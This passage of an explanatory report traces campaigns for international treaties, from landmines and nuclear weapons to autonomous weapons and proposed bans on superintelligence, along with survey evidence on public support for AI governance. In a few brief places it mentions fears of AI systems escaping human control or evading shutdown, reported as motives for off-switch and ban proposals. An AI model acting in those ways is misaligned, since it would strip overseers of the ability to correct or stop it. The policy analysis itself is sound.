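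The court has no police, so it depends on governments to make arrests. In 2023 it issued a warrant for the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, who then stayed away from a summit in South Africa, a member of the court. The next year he visited Mongolia, another member, and nobody arrested him. The coalition had won a court with real legal powers, but it had not built enough support in every member state to make the government use those powers against a powerful neighbour.

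### The nuclear weapons ban

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons began in Australia in 2007 and copied the landmine campaigners. It focused on what nuclear weapons do to people, cities and harvests rather than on deterrence. Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences on these effects in 2013 and 2014. Supporters of a ban then took the matter to the United Nations General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In July 2017, 122 countries adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it, Singapore abstained, and every country with nuclear weapons stayed away.

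The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans members from developing, testing, making, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) reports that 75 countries are members and another 26 have signed but not ratified. If a nuclear-armed country joined, the members would still have to choose an international authority to verify that it had destroyed its weapons. The treaty leaves the design of that authority for later, although the Acheson-Lilienthal report was mostly about such an authority.

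All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the treaty's first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026. Melissa Parke of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons claimed that the treaty had still influenced two of them, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. Britain had just opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans, and France had expanded compensation for victims of its tests. But British veterans had been asking for an inquiry for decades, and neither decision affects either country's nuclear weapons. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons had expired in February, and the two governments had not replaced it.

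### How networks and norms spread

Political scientists built much of their thinking about international campaigns on cases like these. In *Activists beyond Borders* (1998), Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink explain how a group can influence its own government even when that government ignores it, a process they call a boomerang. The group sends information to allies abroad, who persuade their own governments or an international body to put pressure on the group's government. In the late 1970s, for example, relatives of people kidnapped by Argentina's military rulers gave evidence to foreign human rights groups, and the United States cut military aid to Argentina.

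Keck and Sikkink found that such networks do best when the harm is bodily, the victims are plainly innocent, and the chain from cause to harm is short. Landmines fit this description closely, since a photograph of a child with one leg needs little explanation. The government under pressure must also have something to lose. Argentina wanted aid and a good reputation, but networks have much more trouble finding anything that Russia or the United States wants more than its nuclear weapons.

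Sikkink's other theory, written with Martha Finnemore, deals with what happens after a campaign has won its first governments. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), they divide the life of a norm, meaning a shared standard of proper behaviour, into three stages:

1. In the emergence stage, campaigners persuade some governments to adopt the standard.
2. In the cascade stage, other governments follow, often because they want to look respectable, even if nobody at home is demanding it.
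3. In the internalisation stage, officials follow the standard out of habit and hardly discuss it.

A tipping point separates a norm's emergence from its cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink thought that it rarely came before about a third of the world's states had adopted the norm, and that it also depended on which states had done so, because a norm cannot achieve its purpose without certain critical states. By May 1997, about 60 governments supported the landmine ban, close to a third of all states. Britain and France, which had both produced mines, began to support it in the middle of the year, and about 120 countries signed the treaty in December.

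The nuclear weapons ban is a useful test of the theory because it meets only one of the two conditions. Its 75 members are nearly two fifths of the world's states, which passes the numerical threshold, but every critical state has refused to join. There has been no cascade among those states or the allies they protect. A campaign therefore learns little from counting governments unless it also identifies which ones the treaty needs. The theory is also easier to apply in hindsight than in advance, since observers may decide that a state was critical only after its decision has mattered.

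### Who chooses the causes

Most problems never get a campaign, even if they harm as many people as landmines. The American political scientist Charli Carpenter investigated why in *"Lost" Causes* (2014). She held discussions with senior staff of international organisations and charities, mapped the connections between their groups, and followed people trying to get new issues adopted.

Carpenter found that a few well-connected organisations, such as Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross, largely decide which causes the rest take up. Smaller groups treat interest from these organisations as a sign that an issue is serious and winnable. The leading organisations consider how bad a problem is, but also whether it suits their reputation, whether another group already handles it, and who is proposing it. Children born of wartime rape had serious needs, but their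 cause did not fit clearly within the work of organisations focused on either children or sexual violence, and no major campaign for them resulted.

This makes a small number of offices in New York and Geneva very influential. They can spare a good idea years of obscurity by adopting it. They also answer mainly to their boards and donors, so a proposal may fail without any public considering it. A campaign they adopt gains skilled allies with access to diplomats, but not the support of voters in Moscow or Washington.

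### Do such treaties bind the states that matter?

Critics often object that treaties like the landmine ban attract mostly the countries with the least to give up. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued more generally in 1996 that governments may comply with most treaties simply because most treaties require little that they would not have done anyway. The Marshall Islands and Tonga, for example, probably changed no military plans when they joined the Mine Ban Treaty.

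Some members did give up weapons, so the objection is too strong if it means that none gave up anything. Finland joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines, although it has a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia. Members together have destroyed more than 55 million.

Supporters also reply that a treaty can stigmatise a weapon and so change the behaviour of governments that never join. Adam Bower defends this view in *Norms without the Great Powers* (2017), which studies the Mine Ban Treaty and the International Criminal Court. The United States, for example, never joined the mine ban, but after 1991 it used almost no antipersonnel mines, and it exported none for three decades. It voted against the court's statute and in 2002 threatened to cut aid to many members that would not exempt Americans, but in 2005 it let the Security Council refer the killings in Darfur to the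 court.

Some of this restraint might have happened without a treaty. The United States banned mine exports in 1992, five years before the treaty was signed in Ottawa, so the ban was at most a result of the campaign. American forces also had little use for minefields because they mostly fought abroad with air superiority.

The war in Ukraine has been a harder test of the stigma against mines, which has mostly failed to restrain governments. Russia has laid mines there on a scale that Landmine Monitor calls the largest in decades. Ukraine has used and made them despite belonging to the treaty. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) reports that the United States agreed to send Ukraine antipersonnel mines in 2024, and that the Trump administration reversed earlier American limits on their use in 2025. The National's *Landmine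 casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland plans to buy almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers and that Finland plans to start making a million in 2028. Finland would then have about as many as it once destroyed.

Mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. The Monitor counted about 3,500 in 2013. The treaty probably contributed to the earlier fall in casualties by emptying stockpiles and raising money for clearance, though several wars also ended in those years.

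This evidence suggests that stigma restrains governments that can manage without a weapon, whether or not they have joined the treaty. It restrains them much less once they expect to need the weapon to survive. The five countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty are democracies with active human rights groups, yet their parliaments approved withdrawal by large majorities. Lebanon's decision to join during a conflict shows that governments do not all react to danger the same way, but it is only one case.

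### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons were the first use of artificial intelligence to attract a campaign of this kind. Once someone activates such a weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human approval. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when. A drone that a person steers and fires remotely is not autonomous in this sense. Some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence.

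The origins of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots fit Carpenter's theory well, and she used the campaign as one of her cases. In 2009 a few academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and for about three years the large organisations did little with their proposal. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban. The following April it helped start the campaign, along with several groups that had worked on landmines. The campaign now has more than 300 member organisations. It seeks to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest.

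Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum that landmine campaigners had abandoned, where decisions require consensus. After nearly a decade without a treaty, supporters of one turned to the General Assembly as well. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member, has voted on a resolution on these weapons each year since 2023.

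The resolutions on autonomous weapons have become more demanding. The 2023 resolution requested countries' views and a report from the Secretary-General, according to the United Nations record. In *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), Stop Killer Robots welcomed a resolution that set up talks in New York open to all countries. The 2025 resolution asked the experts in Geneva to finish the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations", according to the campaign's *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The resolution of 29 October 2026 called for negotiations on rules, as Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports.

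| First Committee vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

Support has therefore held steady while the request grew from a report to negotiations, a better result than the flat totals show. The totals also obscure the loss of an important supporter, the United States, which voted in favour in 2023 but against in 2026, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. China abstained both times. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher quoted in Excélsior, thinks China is being deliberately ambiguous, since it says it favours a binding agreement once conditions are ripe.

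In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to conclude a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons by 2026. The obvious deadline was the convention's review conference, in Geneva in November 2026. That September the expert group agreed on a text that defined the weapons, with nearly 130 countries taking part, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text left open whether any agreement would be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the conference start negotiations. The United States had suggested a five-year process towards a non-binding document.

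The conference lasted five days, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened on the last night. Its supporters replaced a "protocol", which would have been binding, with an "instrument" that had binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the text still asked countries to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

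The Russian delegation reportedly said that it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Other delegates could not check this claim, and because decisions required consensus, they had to satisfy Russia or leave without an agreement. Putnam saw the same tactic in American warnings about the Senate during the Panama Canal talks.

Observers disagree about how much to blame the United States. Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, holds both it and Russia responsible. But diplomats quoted in Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* accused Russia of deliberately obstructing the talks, while they said the Americans had looked for wording that everyone could accept. Antena 3 also names Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the weapons developers that preferred a non-binding agreement, although it reports that European and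 NATO countries were generally willing to consider a protocol. Some governments evidently found it easier to support negotiations while they expected Russia to prevent them.

The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and insisted a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The critics have the better case, because Russia or the United States can block the result in 2028 just as easily, and the convention has not produced a new weapons law in about 30 years.

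The alternative is to leave the convention, as supporters of the landmine ban did in 1996. More than 100 countries asked in Geneva for new law, so a separate conference with majority voting could probably adopt a treaty. Getting countries outside the treaty to respect it would be harder. In the 1990s retired generals were willing to call landmines dispensable, but armies today are buying more autonomous systems because of what drones have done in Ukraine. Victims of autonomous weapons are also harder to identify, since an investigator who examines a bombed car usually cannot tell whether a person or a computer chose the target.

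## What surveys show about public support for global institutions

In 2025 about three quarters of Americans told pollsters they wanted a treaty banning autonomous weapons and an agency to enforce it. The next year their government voted against starting negotiations. Researchers now measure support for global institutions much more carefully than Gallup did in 1945, when it asked about the atomic bomb. They can test how majority support changes when people learn details, hear an opposing argument or get another option.

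### What a single question leaves out

Most people will probably say yes if a pollster asks whether they agree that the world needs an authority to control AI. Some people tend to agree with any statement that sounds reasonable. The question also gives respondents no details of the authority or alternatives to it, as with Gallup's 1946 question about an international police force.

In a June 2026 survey, support for a ban on more powerful AI systems depended heavily on the alternative offered. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports the answers of 1,007 likely American voters, recruited from online panels that people volunteer to join. The institute, which favours regulation of advanced AI, designed and ran the survey itself and did not say who paid for it. When the choice was between no regulation and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves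 them safe, 63 percent chose the ban and 17 percent chose no regulation. When the alternative to the ban was mandatory safety standards, 66 percent chose the standards and only 21 percent chose the ban. Supporters and opponents of the ban could therefore both quote accurate figures from the survey in their favour.

The wording also favoured the standards, because the institute described them as preventing AI from making bioweapons or evading human control, which few people would oppose. Its highest figures came from agree-or-disagree statements, such as the 86 percent who agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Support for international coordination was much lower, at 55 percent, with 26 percent against. That question was about setting standards with allies, not about a treaty that would include China.

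Researchers get past these problems in two main ways. In a survey experiment, they randomly assign people different versions of a question, so any difference in the answers must come from the version or from chance. In a conjoint experiment, they go further and ask people to choose between packages of features that vary at random, which shows how much each feature affects the choice.

### World government and the United Nations

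In *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, Ghassim and Pauli (2024) used a survey experiment to test the world federalists' central idea. They asked more than 42,000 people in 17 countries about different kinds of world government between 2017 and 2021, according to their EJIL: Talk! summary, *Public majorities worldwide support a democratic world government focused on global issues*. The countries included China, India, Russia, Egypt, Kenya and France, according to Oxford DPIR, the politics department where Ghassim works.

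Two researchers reported in Democracy Without Borders' *New research* that large majorities in the countries surveyed, except the United States, supported a world government that was democratic and dealt only with global issues such as war, poverty and climate change. The organisation campaigns for a more democratic United Nations, so it had an interest in publicising the result.

The proposed government was described as democratic and limited to global issues, which addressed two of the most common objections to world government, that it would be a tyranny and that it would interfere in local matters such as schools. The minimalists of the 1940s wanted similar limits, so this was a fair proposal to test. But "democratic" can mean different things to different people. If seats in a world assembly were proportional to population, India and China would together have over a third of them and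 the United States about 4 percent. Ghassim reported, when announcing the study for the Great Transition Network, that support was stronger in more populous countries. Their citizens may have expected more votes, though the countries differ in many other ways.

Ghassim found in *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit* that most people in 17 countries did not consider global governance highly undemocratic. This view is compatible with wanting a world government, for example to get faster action on climate change. But the finding suggests that many people would accept a more democratic system without feeling that they badly need one.

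The United Nations is a more practical subject, because it already exists and governments could amend its Charter. For *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations* (2022), Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera ran a conjoint experiment in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States. They found widespread support for increasing or at least maintaining the UN's authority over its members. They also found support for giving control to bodies that would represent citizens more directly.

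The phrase "increasing or at least maintaining" covers both people who want a stronger UN and people who are content with the present one. The second group would help defend the UN against a government that wanted to weaken it, but they might not support a new inspectorate. Preferences also depended on whether a respondent's own country would gain or lose influence from a reform. Clark and Sohn's plan would probably have been less popular in the United States for this reason, because the country would have lost its veto.

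### What praise and criticism do

Most people know little about global institutions and rely partly on what others say about them. *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2021) tested how much this matters with almost 10,000 people in Germany, Britain and the United States. Some respondents read a message that praised or criticised an existing body, such as the UN or the International Monetary Fund, while a comparison group read no message. The researchers varied who the message came from and then asked respondents how much confidence they had in the body.

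Criticism changed people's confidence in international bodies more than praise did. Messages from national governments and civil society groups had more effect than messages from the bodies themselves. Messages about how a body made decisions had about as much effect as messages about what it achieved.

If supporters and opponents of a new institution get equal attention, the opponents will probably change more minds. An institution can do little to defend itself, and a proposed one has no press office, so its supporters need politicians and well-known organisations to speak for it. State legislatures that had endorsed world federation in the 1940s withdrew their support once veterans' groups and patriotic societies began to attack it.

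The experiment measured confidence soon after people read a single message. In a real campaign, they would hear both sides many times, often from newspapers and politicians they chose because they already agreed with them. The effects could fade or build up, and this kind of experiment can't show which.

### National or international rules for AI

The most detailed evidence on AI comes from *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, political scientists at Swedish universities. Their survey, run by the company Dynata in December 2025, covered 14,239 people in seven countries. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three pairs each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at people's safety or at innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether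 the rules would be national or international.

Across all seven countries, a proposal for national rules, written by governments to protect people's safety, had about a 56.3 percent chance of being the respondent's choice. Making the rules international, with everything else unchanged, raised the chance by 2.9 percentage points, to 59.2 percent. Changing the purpose of the international rules from safety to innovation lowered it by 12.5 points, to 46.7 percent. The purpose of the rules therefore mattered about four times as much as whether they were national or international.

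In about 43 percent of the pairs included in these figures, both proposals were international or both were national, so the level could not affect the choice. The results imply that when one proposal was international and the other national, the international one won about 52.6 percent of the time. For AI in warfare the effect was larger, at 5.0 points, so the international proposal won about 54.4 percent of such pairs. For AI in the workplace and in policing, the effects were only 2.2 and 1.6 points.

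Even a large effect would not prove that most people prefer international rules, because a conjoint effect combines how many people want a feature with how strongly they want it compared with the other features on offer. For example, four out of ten respondents might always choose an international proposal over a national one. The other six might prefer national rules but care more about the other two features, so they let the level decide only when the proposals are otherwise identical, which happens in a quarter of the pairs that differ in level. The international proposal would then win every such comparison among the four and 37.5 percent among the six. It would win 62.5 percent overall, although six out of ten respondents would rather have national rules.

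The averages also hide large differences between countries. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a proposal's chance of being chosen.

| Country | Safety instead of innovation | Governments instead of firms | International instead of national |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | +14.2 | −3.0 | +7.0 |
| India | +3.0 | +1.6 | +5.4 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
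| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| United States | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4 |
| China | +1.3 | +10.5 | −4.0 |

Some of the small effects could be due to chance, including the American preference for international rules and the Chinese preference for safety. But the last column is bad news for campaigners, because support for international rules was weakest in the United States and China, the two countries that an agreement on the most powerful AI systems would need most. Support was strongest in South Africa, which such an agreement could probably do without.

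People with high incomes, advanced education and professional or managerial jobs cared less about safety than other respondents, by 8.5 points, but were no less favourable to international rules. This is mildly encouraging because legislators and senior officials tend to come from this group, though few of the respondents are likely to have held such posts.

Lundgren and Tallberg described international regulation only as "rules agreed internationally by many countries". They did not mention inspectors, courts or penalties, so their results are weak evidence of how people would react to an institution with such powers. Respondents also had to choose one of the two proposals each time and could not reject both. Their separate ratings suggest that this did not distort the results much, because even the less popular features averaged on the favourable side of the scale.

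Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, came closer to testing support for an institution. Between June and August 2024 they surveyed 45,135 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China. The proposals in the survey varied in how many countries took part, who led the drafting, which kinds of AI were covered, and whether enforcement was global, multilateral, domestic or absent.

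According to their preliminary results, people most strongly preferred agreements with many members. They also preferred the UN as leader and supported some kind of enforcement. People probably preferred the UN partly because neither of the leading AI powers is widely trusted abroad. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a Pew survey of 25 countries in which a median of 37 percent trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, 27 percent trusted China, and 53 percent trusted the European Union.

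Gallego and her colleagues also found that people most often named autonomous weapons and job losses as their main worries about AI, but supported agreements to protect personal data more than agreements on either of these. The researchers suggest that people may think international rules would work better for privacy than for weapons or jobs. If so, a campaign that makes people more afraid of a danger also has to persuade them that a treaty could reduce it.

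### American leadership and multinational oversight

American opinion looks inconsistent because many people want their country to lead the world in AI but also favour sharing control of it. For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026), Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle of RAND, an American research organisation, asked 2,000 adults from RAND's survey panel about both views in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 72 percent rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or higher, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership that high. For the importance of monitoring the most capable systems, the figure was 78 percent.

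Respondents then chose whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose an organisation, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a public-private one, ahead of the US government and private firms.

This is weaker evidence of public support for an international authority than it seems. A public-private partnership could be entirely American, and some respondents may have understood a "multinational partnership" as one between companies. The question was also about running AI systems, whereas a treaty might only limit what others could build.

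The researchers also examined how people's views related to their choices. Someone who rated monitoring at 10 had about 2.3 times the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" as an otherwise similar person who rated it at 6. Those who worried more about Chinese leadership were more likely to choose the US government or private firms, but no more likely to choose a multinational partnership. People who valued American leadership were more likely to choose any of the organisations, though the link was somewhat stronger for the US government than for a multinational partnership. The sample as a whole wanted both leadership and shared oversight, but the people who cared most about competition with China tended to prefer American control.

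A later survey suggests that the desire for leadership is not very intense. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 percent of 3,488 adults called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI development, and another 34 percent called it somewhat important. RAND's 72 percent probably included many people who would call it only somewhat important.

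### Counter-arguments and party

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland gives people arguments on both sides before asking what they think. Experts from each side check that the arguments are accurate and as strong as possible. Its survey of 1,202 adults in July and August 2025 included a question about the treaty against autonomous weapons. The program's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 74 percent favoured it, down from 81 percent in March 2024. *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), the program's other account of the survey, reports that the proposal included a UN agency to monitor and enforce the ban.

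This survey is the best evidence here of public support for an actual institution, because respondents knew it would have powers and had heard the case against it. Between 60 and 64 percent found the opposing arguments convincing, including one that enemies who kept such weapons could gain an advantage. Between 74 and 81 percent found the arguments in favour convincing. At least a third of the sample must therefore have supported the treaty while also finding an argument against it convincing. Opponents would try hardest to win over these people, and in a real campaign the two sides would not be guaranteed equal time.

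The survey used volunteer panels and had a response rate of 7.9 percent, so its sample may differ from the public in ways that weighting cannot correct. If the earlier sample was of similar size, the seven-point fall is probably too large to be due to chance alone. Two surveys are too few to show whether support is declining steadily.

The treaty had the support of 75 percent of Republicans and 77 percent of Democrats. The AI Policy Institute also found small differences between the parties on most safety measures. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center in June and July 2026, found a much larger gap on regulation. Among Democrats, 80 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 58 percent of Republicans.

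The difference probably arises because asking what the government has done invites people to judge the president, who was a Republican at the time. Most voters have not yet had to connect a treaty with a party leader. Dellmuth and Tallberg's results suggest that if President Trump criticized a specific treaty, support for it would fall, probably most among Republicans. He could argue that the treaty threatened American leadership in AI, which 54 percent of Republicans in the Pew survey considered extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats.

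### How much people care

These surveys mostly measure which side people take. They are much less informative about salience, meaning how much the issue matters to people. In 1945, most people had opinions about control of the atomic bomb, but its salience was very low. The AI Policy Institute found that 74 percent of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, though a voter can expect this without intending to change their own vote.

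When the Annenberg researchers asked Americans in early 2026 whether the federal government or the states should take the lead in regulating AI, 33 percent were unsure. The researchers interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, so they could also measure how consistent each person's answers were. For the expected effect of AI on the country, the correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean the first answer perfectly predicted the second. The share expecting a negative effect fell only from 42 to 39 percent. Overall opinion can therefore look stable while many people change their answers, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

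Data centres, the large buildings full of computers that AI companies need, provoke a stronger reaction. Opposition to building them locally rose from 49 to 61 percent between the two Annenberg surveys, and strong opposition rose from 31 to 44 percent. People who strongly oppose a building near their home can attend a council meeting and vote against a local official. In the 1970s, the parent institute of the World Order Models Project had hoped to find local concerns of this kind and connect them to global problems.

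Opposition to data centres is also difficult to connect to support for an international authority. Stopping a data centre in one county may only move it to another county or country. Some of the opposition also depends on the lack of rules. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57 percent preferred a local ban when the alternative was data centres without rules for AI, but only 38 percent did when the alternative was data centres with safeguards, including safety requirements and job protections. Organisers could recruit people through this issue, but many recruits might be satisfied with domestic rules and see no need for an international authority.

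### China and other gaps

Even the best studies cover countries and social groups unevenly. Neither of the two AI conjoint studies included Russia, whose delegation blocked binding negotiations on autonomous weapons in 2026. In India and South Africa, Lundgren and Tallberg's online panels included few people with little education. To correct for this, Dynata gave some Indian respondents about 17 times the average weight, so India's results depend heavily on a small number of people.

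China is harder to study, though several of these researchers surveyed people there. Pew's 25 countries did not include it. Lundgren and Tallberg found that Chinese respondents rated every kind of proposal higher than people elsewhere did, and attribute this mainly to a different way of using rating scales. Making people choose between two proposals removes that problem, but it does not help if respondents worry about who will see their answers or choose what they think is their government's position.

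Chinese respondents' preference for national rules was also weaker than their preference for rules written by governments instead of firms. A proposal for international safety rules written by governments would still have about a 54 percent chance of being chosen by a Chinese respondent. Gallego and her colleagues report that Chinese respondents, like the others, preferred agreements led by the UN. But all the proposals in that study were international, so respondents could not choose purely national rules.

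These results suggest that Chinese people might accept an international agreement on AI if their government negotiated it, but they do not show that anyone in China could make the government negotiate. Chinese citizens cannot vote their leaders out or freely organise a campaign for a treaty, so even a large majority in favour would not be a constituency in the sense used here.

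## Campaigns for international limits on AI, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for six months. No major company stopped. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* reports that the letter's best-known signer, Elon Musk, was quietly founding a competing AI company at the time. In May another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement, which did not require them to change anything they were doing.

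Campaigners have since shifted their attention from AI companies to governments. Most now focus on superintelligence (AI that would far exceed humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) and on an agreement that would include both the United States and China.

### Public statements

The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025 with a 30-word statement. Castanet reported that its signers called for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agreed it could be done safely and under control, and the public strongly supported it. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, as well as Prince Harry, evangelical Christian leaders, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The organisers also recruited the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, hoping to reach Donald Trump's supporters.

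Max Tegmark, the institute's president, did not expect company heads to sign, because each feared that a rival would overtake him. He wanted to stigmatise the race to superintelligence "to the point where the U.S. government just steps in". His plan relies on prominent people to change what is considered respectable and on officials to follow, but it does not specify what officials would lose by refusing to step in. Bannon's audience could vote against officials who refused, but his signature is not evidence that it will.

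The statement does not propose an institution, so nobody is responsible for deciding when scientists agree or how much public support is enough. One signer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote that it was not a ban "in the usual sense" and only required adequate safety measures. Other signers presumably took the word "prohibition" literally, but they don't need to settle the difference until somebody drafts a treaty.

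In March 2026 about 40 organisations endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. Besides AI campaign groups, they included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America. The teachers' union has about 1.8 million members and spends heavily on elections, which gives politicians a reason to listen to it.

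These organisations also have other concerns, as the churches in the League of Nations Union did. Actors want control over digital copies of their faces and voices, and teachers want a say over the software in their classrooms. Congress or a state legislature could meet both demands without negotiating with China. The declaration brought in groups that can reward and punish officials, but it is unclear how much of that power they would use for an international agreement.

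### Legislators in Britain, Canada and the United States

ControlAI, a British non-profit, seeks support directly from legislators. By June 2026, more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties had backed its call for stronger safeguards on advanced AI, according to IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament*. That was about 7 percent of the roughly 1,400 members of Parliament's two chambers. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, claimed the support of more than 150 legislators across Britain and Canada that month.

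Miotti described his plan for an agreement in an essay for the online magazine Persuasion. The United States would first prohibit superintelligence at home and then form a group of countries that did the same. The group would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone outside it who tried to build superintelligence. He thinks countries could check one another's compliance because advanced AI needs a large and visible industry. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. The data centres use as much power as small cities and show up on satellite images.

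Miotti is probably right that a government would struggle to hide a very large data centre. It is harder to tell from outside what the computers are doing, since the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Miotti also admits that the method may stop working within years if better algorithms and smaller chips let people build dangerous systems with fewer resources. If the campaign takes too long to win a treaty, inspectors could be unable to enforce it.

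In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that it would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence, and have the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could contribute to it. It would also commit Britain to seeking an international prohibition. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security by making the authorities powerless. Officials who had to wait for proof of that ability would act too late, so the ban would depend mostly on the rules about precursors.

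Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, and that the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill is unlikely to pass because bills from individual members rarely become law without the government's help. The Commons had scheduled the bill's next debate for 13 November. The same article reports that the government also rejected a "kill switch" for dangerous systems. The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones had proposed the switch in an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

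ControlAI has won a hearing and a draft law, but no commitment from a government. Its campaign could still matter if Britain took up the cause as Canada took up the landmine ban. A British law would bind Google DeepMind's London headquarters, though most other leading developers are American or Chinese.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a similar bill in the United States. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the two countries' bills to growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control. The American bill would permanently ban superintelligence and halt advanced AI development until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence has set safety rules. Companies that broke the law could be broken up, and their executives could face decades in prison. The bill lapses with the present Congress, but Sanders said in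 early December that he would revive it in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

The department would be an American regulator, although the sponsors also want other countries to adopt matching limits. If the bill passed, the United States would have an agency with expertise and something to offer in negotiations. But the country would also have halted its own companies before China had agreed to anything, which opponents would certainly point out.

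### Employees of the AI companies

In July 2026 employees of AI companies began signing a public letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,386 signers by 6 October, according to Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026). The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means to slow the development of the most advanced AI systems. Their reasons were that AI may soon automate AI research and that competition between companies and countries makes it hard for anyone to slow down alone.

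This is a smaller request than a ban, because the signers want governments to be able to pause AI development but leave open when they should do so. The preparations could be much the same, since a government must be able to count chips and verify training before it can enforce either a pause or a ban. Even a senator who thinks superintelligence is decades away can support the research.

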